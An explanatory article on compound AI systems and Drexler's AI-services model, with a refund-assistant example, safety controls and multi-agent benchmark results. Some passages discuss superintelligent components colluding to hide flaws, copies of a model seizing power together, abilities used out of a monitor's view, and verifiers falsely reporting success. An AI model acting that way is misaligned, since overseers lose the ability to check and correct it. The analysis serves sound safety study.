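# Compound AI systems and the AI-services model: which service-like safety properties current systems have

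## What is a compound AI system?

A compound AI system does a task with several interacting parts, such as model calls, document search, software tools and ordinary code. One example is a customer-service assistant that looks up an order and consults the shop's policy before it replies. Another is a coding assistant that searches a project's files, edits them and runs the tests. The term dates from 2024, but the idea of AI as a collection of parts is older. In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many task-focused services, and that this structure would have safety advantages over a single autonomous agent. He called this Comprehensive AI Services (the AI-services model, for short).

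*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), a post on the Berkeley AI research laboratory's blog, defined a compound AI system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components". A component is any part of the system that has its own inputs and outputs, such as a retriever that searches documents, an external tool, or one of several calls to a model. An AI model, by contrast, is a statistical model, such as one that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

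This definition is broad. The post's examples include Google's practice of asking its Gemini model the same exam question 32 times and returning the most common answer if enough of the answers agreed. They also include ChatGPT Plus with its web browser, code interpreter and image generator. Readers can therefore infer very little from the label alone about how separate a system's parts are or what each part can do.

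### The model and the software around it

A large language model takes in text and produces text. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. Software around the model does everything else in a product, from keeping track of a conversation to trying again after an error. Engineers call that software a harness or a scaffold, and don't agree on where one ends and the other begins. The distinction between model and product matters more, because two products with the same model can behave quite differently if their harnesses differ. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of "an agent" measures the harness and the model working together. Good results for a bare model therefore don't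 show how a product built on it will behave.

Developers usually use a model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. In one model call, the developer's program sends text to the provider's servers, which run the model and send back its output.

The context is all the text and other data the model receives for that call, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of earlier steps. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the software company Datadog that draws on monitoring data from more than a thousand of its customers, estimated that system prompts made up 69% of model input in March 2026. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to resend anything that should affect the next answer. This is usually why an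 assistant seems to remember how a conversation began.

A tool call is a model's structured request for outside software to run a named function. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the format of their inputs and outputs, the model determines when to request one, and "the model never runs anything on its own". According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request consists of an identifier, the tool's name and an input that must fit a schema, which is a machine-checkable description of a message's required fields and data types.

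OpenAI's *function calling* guide illustrates the full exchange with a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a list of available tools, and the model returns a tool call. The application runs the matching code, then sends back the question, the tool definitions, the tool call and its result, and the model answers that it is 25°C. Before the code runs, ordinary software can inspect or refuse the tool call. Who controls this step varies. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines.

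In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system finds relevant text and gives it to the model before the model answers. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) describes the usual method. Software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the user's question into a vector too, then picks the few chunks whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. It adds those chunks to the model's context alongside the question.

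Something has to decide which component runs next and what it receives. That is the orchestrator, and it can be a few lines of code or itself a model. (Some frameworks reserve the word for a controller that manages several agents.)

### One request through a refund assistant

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that handles customers' messages. A router reads each message and picks the model and instructions for it. For refunds, a retriever finds the relevant policy, a model drafts a decision, a tool looks up the order, a second model checks the draft, and a payment tool sends the money. The example is ordinary. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses refund requests to illustrate routing, and customer service was the most common main use of agents, at 26.5%, in LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, surveyed 1,340 people.

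A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

| Component | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Router | The customer's message | The label "refund" |
| Retriever | The message | Two passages of policy: damaged goods qualify for a refund within 30 days of delivery; refunds go to the original card |
| Drafting model, first call | Instructions, the message, the two passages, a description of the order-lookup tool | A tool call: look up order 4471 |
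| Order-lookup tool | The order number | One kettle, £38, delivered nine days ago, no refund so far |
| Drafting model, second call | Everything from its first call, plus the tool call and the order record | A decision to refund £38 and a reply to the customer |
| Checking model | The draft, the passages and the order record | "Approve" |
| Payment tool | The order number and the amount | A payment reference |

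The orchestrator here is a short ordinary program that passes each output to the next component. It calls the payment tool only if the checking model returns "approve"; otherwise it sends the case to a member of staff. The payment tool never receives the customer's message, so the customer's words can affect it only by changing the order number or the amount. In this version, the checking model doesn't receive the message either. That protects it from a manipulative customer, but it also prevents it from detecting when the drafting model has misread the complaint.

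A drafting model can write "we have refunded your £38" whether or not any money has moved. Anthropic makes the same point about a flight-booking agent in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Its sample test for a refund agent checks the records for a processed refund. It also checks for calls to three tools, one that verifies identity, one that pays no more than 100, and one that sends a confirmation. The shop's assistant has no identity tool and relies on the customer having logged in, an assumption that a list of components won't show.

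### The system as a graph

Engineers often draw such a system as a graph, with a node for each component and an arrow, or edge, wherever the output of one becomes the input of another. In the simplest version, which *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) adopts, the arrows never lead back to an earlier node. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, give a more general form that lets edges switch on and off:

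$$Y_i = f_i(X_i;\,\Theta_i), \qquad X_i = \bigoplus_{j:\,c_{ji}(\tau)=1} Y_j$$

Component $i$ applies its operation $f_i$ to an input $X_i$ to produce an output $Y_i$. Its settings $\Theta_i$ include numbers, such as a model's weights, and text, such as its prompt. The second equation forms the input by joining the outputs $Y_j$ of every component whose edge to $i$ is active. The switch $c_{ji}(\tau)$ turns that edge on (1) or off (0) depending on the state $\tau$, which covers the user's request and whatever the components have produced so far. In the refund assistant, the edge from the checking model to the payment tool is active only when the verdict is "approve". If the shop let the checking model return a faulty draft for revision, the graph would contain a loop, and a component could run many times on one request.

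An arrow in a diagram of a compound system may show where data goes, or only which component runs next. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the arrows determine only which node runs next, and each node reads from a shared state and writes its result back to it. The diagram of the refund assistant looks the same either way, but with a shared state the payment tool could read the customer's message, the draft and everything else stored there, unless the programmer prevents it.

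The diagram also shows the system's design rather than what happened in a particular run. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the template (the reusable design), the realized graph (the structure used in a particular run) and the trace (the sequence of states, actions, observations and costs that the run produced). When a customer asks where a parcel is, the system uses the same template as it did for the owner of the cracked kettle, but the realized graph doesn't include a payment.

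### Fixed workflows and agents

In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which a model directs its own process and use of tools. The refund assistant above is a workflow. The shop could build an agent from nearly the same parts by giving one model the policy search, the order lookup, the checker and the payment tool, and running it in a loop until it stops calling tools. The agent could handle a customer who wants half the order refunded and the other half sent to a new address, even though nobody wrote a path for that case. But the model could now make the payment before running the check, unless code outside the model prevents it.

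Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they behave predictably, and agents for tasks that take an unforeseeable number of steps. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. Some designs fall between the two. Yue and colleagues sort systems by whether their structure becomes fixed before deployment, at the start of a run or during it.

Fixed paths were the norm among systems in use in 2025. Between April and November of that year, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, although the researchers and many of the builders called the systems agents. One such system, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies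 risks in that order, and the model has freedom only within each step. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, in a sandbox closed off from live systems. Builders of 60 of the surveyed systems reported how many steps their system ran before a person intervened, and for 68% of these systems it was at most ten. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and models have since become much better at long tasks, so the study is better evidence of why teams constrain their systems (they cited reliability and control) than of how many still do.

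### Why developers build them, and how common they are

Zaharia and colleagues gave four reasons for the shift from models to systems. First, building a system can be a cheaper way to improve results than more training. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%, but sampling many answers from the existing model and testing each might raise it to 80%. Second, a model's knowledge stops at its training data, whereas a retriever can supply current documents and restrict them to those the user has permission to see. Third, systems let developers vary how much they spend on each task, since code completion has to be cheap and a legal opinion can cost more. Fourth, systems give developers more control. Training can't guarantee that a model will avoid a behaviour, but software around the model can filter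 its outputs or check its facts.

That last reason comes closest to Drexler's argument, though the post also notes that a chatbot combined with a content filter can have security risks that the individual models lack. Whether dividing up the work improves results also has to be tested, since the contest figures were illustrative, not measured.

In 2024 the same post reported, citing colleagues at the data company Databricks, that 60% of applications built on language models used some form of RAG and 30% used chains of several steps. Most newer figures measure something other than how applications are built. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reported that 78% of the companies on its platform used two or more families of models by October 2025, and Datadog found in 2026 that more than 70% of organisations used three or more models. But a company can use three models in three unconnected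 products, so neither figure shows that the typical product combines them. Databricks also reported that use of multi-agent systems grew 327% in four months, but it had launched the product behind that figure in July 2025, so the growth started from almost nothing.

Figures for individual systems are scarcer. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 59% of deployed agents coordinated more than one model, but that is only about 13 of the 22 systems whose builders answered the question. This share understates how common compound systems are, because one model with a retriever and a few tools also meets the Berkeley definition. However, Datadog found that 59% of requests to agentic applications led to only one service call, and 18% led to three or more. The typical product of 2026 therefore seems to be a compound system, but often a shallow one, in which one model handles most of the task with the help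 of a few tools.

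## What did the AI-services model expect from a system of parts?

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, published Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019, shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model. Much AI safety research at the time concerned a single, very capable agent that would improve itself, pursue goals in the world and be opaque to outside observers. Drexler replied that people want AI for the tasks it performs, and that a collection of services could perform all of them without such an agent.

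In the AI-services model, a service is a task performed for a client, which can be a person or another program. Large services call on smaller ones. Developing new services is also a service, so the collection could take on any new task. No single part could do everything or would need to rewrite itself.

He offered this both as a description of how developers already built AI and as advice to keep building it that way. Surveys of products can test the description, but they can't show whether building systems from parts makes them safer, which the advice depends on.

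### Controlling parts that nobody can read

Developers usually can't tell what the intermediate numbers in a deep-learning system's computation mean. Drexler thought it unwise to count on that changing. He argued that developers could still control a component at its boundaries, by choosing what goes in, how much it can hold and what it keeps.

The simplest argument is about inputs. A component can't use or pass on information it never receives, in training or in operation, even if the components communicate in a private code. It may be able to infer a little of what it wasn't given, but nobody could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics alone. In the refund assistant, the payment tool never receives the customer's complaint, so it couldn't leak the complaint even if it were a neural network that nobody understood.

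Drexler listed six controls that developers can apply without understanding a model's insides:

| Control | What developers do | Why it should work on an opaque component |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge metering | Choose what information reaches the component | It can't use or reveal what it never received |
| Model distillation | Train a smaller model to imitate a larger one | A smaller model has room for less information |
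| Checkpoint and restart | Save the component's state and later return to it | Going back discards whatever it has picked up since |
| Focused curricula | Train the component on material for its own task | Abilities far from that task don't develop |
| Specialist composition | Join several specialists to do a complex task | No part needs every ability |
| Optimisation as a constraint | Penalise computing costs and side effects in training | Unneeded abilities are costly, so training removes them |

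Knowledge metering and restarting depend only on what a computer stores, so they should work for almost any component. Focused curricula and optimisation depend on a prediction about training that has held up poorly. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. Developers have since found it worthwhile to train one large model on broad data (a foundation model) and use it for translation, planning and much else. This also weakens metering, because a model that has learned from a large part of the web already has most of what a developer might want to withhold. The developer can then control mainly the information in each request.

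Drexler makes an argument elsewhere in the report that fits this situation better. Good translation requires wide knowledge of subjects such as sport, history and chemistry, but that knowledge doesn't widen a translation system's task, which is still to take in text and return text. By the same reasoning, the shop's drafting model can know any amount of chemistry as long as all it can do is write drafts and request order lookups. The software around the model then sets the limit, which no longer depends on what the model doesn't know.

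Drexler also wanted components to stay fixed while in use. Developers can test a fixed component on its own and reuse it elsewhere, whereas one that keeps learning may soon differ from the version they tested. He also wanted redundant components, control over computing resources, and monitoring of what passes between parts.

Monitoring works even when the parts are opaque, because the services a system calls show what kind of work it is doing. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to one that helps synthesise neurotoxins should raise an alarm. This depends on the dangerous ability being in a separate service. Drexler expected that a system trained with an efficient outside tool wouldn't develop the same ability internally. But a foundation model may have the ability before anyone connects it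 to a tool, and it could then use that ability without making a call that a monitor could detect.

### Checks among parts that nobody trusts

Engineers often ask for competing designs, send them to outside reviewers and have a "red team" attack the result. The reviewers and attackers must be independent of the designers. Drexler thought AI services would naturally provide this independence, because developers would produce many different systems for different tasks. He cited an argument that several all-purpose agents might not provide it, because if they were intelligent enough, they would arrive at the same knowledge and the same way of making decisions, and would in effect be one agent.

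He then considered a harder case, in which each component is superintelligent and may try to deceive its users. Suppose some components propose answers and others criticise them. Drexler argues that an agreement among them to hide a flaw would be fragile. If one honest critic is enough to expose the flaw, every added critic makes the deception harder to sustain. Critics with different training and opposed objectives have less reason to take part. And a critic that starts every problem from the same fixed state, with no memory of earlier ones, can't reward others for cooperating earlier. Drexler restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) and added the condition that information should pass between components only through limited channels.

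The refund assistant meets some of these conditions. Its models keep nothing between requests and receive only what the orchestrator passes on. But it has only one checker, and if the shop uses the same model for drafting and checking, the two calls share all their training. The checker may then misread the policy in the same way as the drafter, even if neither is deceptive.

### Building up from components

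Drexler argued that developers build AI systems by joining components rather than by dividing a unified system. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions, for example, has separate parts for vision, planning, speech recognition and language. He was responding to critics who had objected that dividing AI into separate services could make it expensive to develop.

He expected this to last, for the same reasons that firms employ specialists. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them at the same time, and merging the two jobs would bring little benefit. A single opaque system that did both would reproduce this division of labour internally, where nobody could see it.

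He cited as evidence a translation system in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. These networks developed their specialities during training, without anyone assigning them. The system is good evidence that dividing labour helps, but much weaker evidence for the safety argument, because parts that emerge in training don't come with a known task or an interface that people can read.

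Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, made a similar point in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He accepted that advanced AI might be modular, but doubted that modules with jobs people can specify and understand could compete with modules that training had shaped freely. To write his comments, he had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas would share that impression with a service for writing essays. He added that if a service didn't need a known task, each lobe of the human brain would count as one, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways. One language model now both understands ideas and writes essays, which supports Ngo's view, at least on that example.

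Ngo objected that powerful services are hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine into anything competitive. He was especially concerned about the component that combines them. To direct other services on unfamiliar tasks, it would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans, which could make it the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would propose building this overseer from bounded services too, in which case their disagreement is about how well such an overseer would perform. The problem arises in the agent version of the refund workflow, where a model decides when to pay, but not in the workflow itself.

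### What software engineers mean by a service

Drexler expected AI services to follow the rest of the software industry, where engineers define the parts of a system by what they do and how other programs call them. Service-oriented architecture takes this approach furthest. Its programs, which often have different owners, offer their functions to one another through published interfaces. The *Reference Model for Service Oriented Architecture 1.0*, a 2006 OASIS standard, illustrates the idea with household electricity. A customer has to open an account and know the plug type, voltage and maximum load, but doesn't need to know how the utility generates the power.

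Like Drexler's components, a service is therefore opaque to its users, who can't see its code. But the programmers of an ordinary service can read its code and usually work out what it will do with a given request, while nobody can yet read a large neural network that way.

Thomas Erl's textbook chapter *Service-Orientation* (2007) lists eight design principles, five of which bear most directly on AI systems. An explicit contract states what a service can do and what form its inputs and outputs take. Loose coupling means a service and its users depend on each other as little as possible, so each can change separately. A stateless service keeps nothing from one request to the next, so any copy of it can handle any request. Discoverability means people or programs that might use the service can find it and understand what it offers, often through a searchable registry. Reusability means the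 service isn't tied to one purpose. For example, the shop's order lookup could also serve its delivery staff.

Companies adopted these principles mainly to make different systems work together and to make changes cheaper. Safety was a lesser concern, and the principles weaken it in some respects. *Architecting Service-Oriented Systems* (Bianco, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) found that loose coupling and composition both tend to make a system less secure. Other organisations' services may contain insecure code, and combining several harmless pieces of data can reveal something secret.

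Composition also reduces reliability. If a request needs $n$ services, and service $i$ is available a fraction $a_i$ of the time, the whole chain is available a fraction

$$A = a_1 \times a_2 \times \cdots \times a_n$$

of the time, provided that the services fail independently. Three services at 99% give about 97%. The seven steps of the refund assistant, at 99% each, would give about 93%.

Bianco and colleagues also say that one service can replace another without disrupting users only if both the interface and the expected behaviour stay the same. Software can check the interface automatically, but behaviour is harder to check, particularly for a language model, which can return a valid message containing a different decision.

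### Drexler's later assessments

In 2023 Drexler conceded that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He didn't think this refuted the AI-services model, because developers can fit a general model to a narrow role with further training or a prompt, so generality makes specialisation easier. He also acknowledged that general agents might be more directly within reach than he had thought. His defence is reasonable where it concerns roles, but a prompt that gives a model a narrow role doesn't remove its other abilities, and part of the 2019 argument relied on those abilities being absent.

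Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) identified the same gap. Barnett had understood the report to describe developers training a new model from scratch for every task, and he argued that it had neglected foundation models. One commenter on the post went further, arguing that copies of GPT-4, then a leading model, had the same memories and largely the same values, so if they ever tried to seize power they would do it as one entity. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service whose copies didn't plot or coordinate, and that general workers can still fill specialised jobs.

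Both had a point, because they were testing different parts of Drexler's argument. The copies' shared origin makes their checks less independent, but developers can still control what each copy receives and which tools it can use.

By January 2026 Drexler sounded more confident. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he wrote that compound systems "have become dominant", that orchestration had become central, and that developments fitted the logic of his framework. He supported this with the 2024 Berkeley post and two of his own essays. His description of how developers build products is broadly right, although one general model with a few tools does not closely resemble the differentiated services of the 2019 report.

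In the same essay, Drexler made the stronger claim that a system's structure can produce trustworthy results even when individual components are unreliable, because no component is critical. The refund assistant does not meet this demanding condition, since the system pays the refund if the checking model wrongly approves a bad draft. Drexler acknowledged that deceptive models, models that exploit flaws in how developers measure success, and human misuse remain risks, and he regards them as problems for engineering and governance.

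### Form without safety

In 2019, Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services joined together might develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour. He wanted research on how to prevent that, including research on agents. He did not claim that any particular control would be sufficient.

The main doubt about the AI-services model is that a system can look like a collection of services but lack the properties that would make it safe. Suppose the shop keeps every component of its refund assistant but puts all the data in one shared store, uses one model for both drafting and checking, and lets that model call the payment tool directly. A diagram would still show the same components, but the customer's message could reach all of them, the checker would share the drafter's blind spots, and the model could issue a refund before it was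 checked.

Software engineers have met this problem before. Bianco and colleagues describe a common misconception, which they attribute mostly to vendors, that a company gets a good architecture just by adopting service orientation or buying the infrastructure for it. They point out that the same pattern can produce good or bad architectures.

A defender of Drexler can fairly reply that the careless shop ignored the controls he recommended. If so, the spread of compound systems confirms only his description of systems built from parts, not the use of those controls. Developers may build from parts because it is cheaper or gives better results, and neither reason requires them to isolate the parts or check them independently. Finding out whether they have done so requires checking each property separately.

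### Nine properties to test

The properties below combine Drexler's controls with the principles of service-oriented software.

| Property | Test | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit interface | Does a schema state what the component accepts and returns, and does software reject anything else? | Service-oriented software |
| Safe composition | Can developers join components that work separately without creating failures or powers that none had alone? | Both |
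| Isolation | If an attacker controls one component's output, do the other components keep to their own tasks? | AI-services model |
| Controlled retention | Do the operators decide what the system keeps after a request, and can they erase it? | Both |
| Traceable knowledge | Can a reader follow a factual statement in the output back to the document or record that supplied it? | AI-services model |
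| Specialisation | Does each component have only the abilities and access that its task requires? | AI-services model |
| Replaceability | Can developers replace one component without having to adjust the others? | Service-oriented software |
| Independent checks | Does the checker catch errors that the component it checks is prone to make? | AI-services model |
| Limits with records | Does software outside the model enforce limits on what it does and spends, and keep a record from which someone can reconstruct events? | Both |

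Traceable knowledge goes beyond anything in the 2019 list. With knowledge metering, an operator knows what a component could have drawn on, but tracing an answer requires knowing what it did draw on. Isolation is also a stricter requirement here than in ordinary software, because a language model may act on instructions in an ordinary message, while an attacker on ordinary software usually has to find a fault in the code.

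A system can pass one test and fail another, and small design differences can decide the result. In the original refund assistant, the block on unapproved payments is an enforced limit because the orchestrator's code imposes it. If the shop had only told a model in its prompt to wait for approval, the block would be an instructed limit, which the model might disregard. Even the original design meets only half of the last test, because none of its components records what happened.

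## When does dividing work among components improve results?

Drexler expected developers to keep building AI from parts because specialists would do better work together than one general system. In controlled tests with the same models and step limit, dividing the work raised success by 81% on one set of tasks and cut it by 70% on another. Dividing work lets models run in parallel and keeps irrelevant material out of each one's context. But each model has only part of the information, and when one passes work to the next, the next doesn't receive anything left out of the message.

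Most of the experiments concern multi-agent systems, in which several model instances, each with its own context, exchange messages about one task. The alternative is a single agent that does the whole task in one context with the same tools.

### Four ways to divide a task

In a fixed chain, such as the refund assistant, each component passes its output to the next in an order the developer chose. The developer can test every step and put checks between steps. However, later steps receive only what earlier ones pass on. If a customer writes that the cracked kettle burned her hand and the drafting model records only "damaged goods", later steps will receive no record of the injury.

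Parallel workers each take a piece of the task, or each attempt all of it, and a merger combines the results by counting votes or writing a summary. This lets the system explore more possibilities, but the workers can't respond to what the others find and may make incompatible choices. If a customer complains about three items from one order, three workers might each refund the same delivery charge.

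A lead model can instead decide during the run how to split the task, write instructions for subagents and read their reports. This suits tasks whose parts nobody can list beforehand. It also keeps the lead model's context short. In a customer-service example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a subagent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and passes on the 50 to 100 that matter. The lead model can't easily tell what a report left out, though, and a vague instruction may send a subagent after the wrong thing. (The shop doesn't need a second model for this, because its order lookup is a database query that returns only a few fields.)

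In a proposer-critic arrangement, one model produces a draft and another checks it for faults, then approves it or sends it back. Separate contexts can help here because the critic's context doesn't include the reasoning that led to a mistake. Anthropic recommends this arrangement where checking needs little background, as when a verifier runs a program's tests without any record of how the program was written. It warns that verifiers often run only one or two tests and report success when those pass.

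### The arithmetic of a chain

Success rates multiply along a chain, just as the availability of services does. If $n$ independent steps each succeed with probability $p$, all of them succeed with probability $p^n$, so ten steps at 98% give $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. If a check after each step catches and repairs a fraction $r$ of the failures, the chain succeeds with probability

$$P = \left[\,p + r(1-p)\,\right]^n$$

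Repairing half the failures raises each step to 99% and the chain to about 90%.

Dividing ten steps among components doesn't by itself improve results, because the steps' success rates multiply in the same way when a single agent takes them all. Division helps if narrower steps are more reliable or if it makes room for checks, but it hurts if handoffs lose information. For example, if each step's success rate dropped from 98% to 97%, the chain's would fall from about 82% to about 74%.

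Checks can also do damage. Suppose the checker repairs half of the failures but spoils 1% of the correct results. Each step then succeeds $0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.5$, or 98.02%, of the time, and the chain is back at 82%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derived the general condition for agents that revise their answers after reading one another's. If a wrong answer becomes right with probability $a$ and a right answer becomes wrong with probability $b$, revision improves accuracy only while accuracy is below

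$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.01$, that limit is 98%. A more reliable component produces fewer errors for a critic to fix and more correct outputs that the critic could make worse.

Steps in real systems rarely fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same difficult requests, more chains succeed than the formula predicts, but a checker that also often fails on those requests will repair fewer failures.

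### The same models in different arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs. In the independent design, a program simply joined the workers' outputs. The centralised design had a lead model, the decentralised one had workers debate as equals, and the hybrid combined a lead model with some messages between workers. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts and tools the same. It also matched the total number of steps, so the single agent had more turns than each worker in a team. The later version covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark.

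| Benchmark | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
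| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Financial research divides well because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the lead model combines what they find. In the PlanCraft benchmark, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. When a team did the task, one agent handled the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Their messages to each other used up steps the task needed. Kim and colleagues scored the two benchmarks as almost equally complex, so the difference in results probably comes from how much each step depends on the one before.

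Differences of one to three points in the middle of the table mean little. Each combination on the two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, covered only 20 tasks, so its score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They fitted a statistical model in which the benefit of more agents is proportional to $0.040 - 0.236z$, where $z$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at $z \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to 45%. The rule matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of a model with one of the two programming benchmarks.

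The direction makes sense because a critic can add little to a reliable component, but the exact figure is poorly supported. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 lost its significance when the researchers corrected for testing many factors at once. They call this saturation their most robust finding, but the coefficient that stayed significant after correction shows only that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

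The paper also reports that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and that a lead model limited this to 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong results. The share of failed tasks rose from 53% with a single agent to 63% with independent agents, but stayed close to 53% with a lead model.

Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate that under a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient team size for building web applications at about eight agents, but it measures efficiency by tokens used per agent, which doesn't account for the quality of the result.

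### Searching and writing

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, is the best-known case for dividing work. A lead model plans the research, starts three to five subagents that search in parallel, and combines their findings. A separate pass then adds citations. On Anthropic's internal test, this system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 (65 companies, according to *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*). The single agent had to search one company at a time and failed to answer the question.

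The comparison didn't hold token use equal. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while its single agents used about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic presents this as a reason to use several agents, since together they can use more tokens than fit in one context. That is a real advantage for a search as wide as the one for board members, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work rather than from using more tokens.

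In the same month, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition (which makes the coding agent Devin), published "Don't Build Multi-Agents". As *Cognition / Devin* summarises it, Yan's first principle was that agents should share their full history, not just messages. His second, which LangChain quotes, was that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". In his hypothetical example, two subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird misunderstand their tasks. One makes a background in the style of Super Mario, the other makes a bird that doesn't match it, and a third agent has to combine their work. He preferred a single agent that keeps one continuous history and compresses it when it grows too long.

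Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. LangChain points out that Anthropic's subagents mostly read, while a single agent writes the final report. Duplicate reading wastes some money, but two subagents editing the same program can break it. By April 2026, Cognition had changed its advice and built several multi-agent arrangements into Devin. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), these arrangements let extra agents contribute analysis but keep the writing in a single sequence. One uses a reviewer that starts without the coding agent's history. According to Cognition's figures, reported by the technology blog gu-log, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed code change, about 58% of them severe. The figures don't show how many bugs the coding agent would have found by spending the same tokens on rereading its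 own work.

### How divided systems fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, human experts examined runs of five software frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The failures fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or the roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The collection later grew to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which a language model labelled, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

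Two forecasting cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrate the last two groups. In a fixed chain of agents, the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a system where agents criticised one another, pressure to agree led the agents to drop a correct minority view.

Cemri and colleagues tried clearer roles and different orchestration, but neither was enough. Their catalogue of failures covers only multi-agent systems, so it doesn't show how much dividing the work contributes to those failures. A single agent can also misread its task or stop too early. Of the failures they list, only misalignment between agents requires more than one agent.

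### Comparisons at equal cost

A fair test gives the single agent as much computing as the team. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this for thinking tokens, the ones a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They began with an argument from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that a team writes on the basis of $C$. Then

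$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material the agents wrote them from, so a perfect reader of the whole context does at least as well as a perfect reader of the messages.

Real models read long or noisy contexts imperfectly, so a team may do better. The inequality also assumes that $C$ contains all the evidence from the start, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's research system, whose subagents fetch pages that the lead model has never seen.

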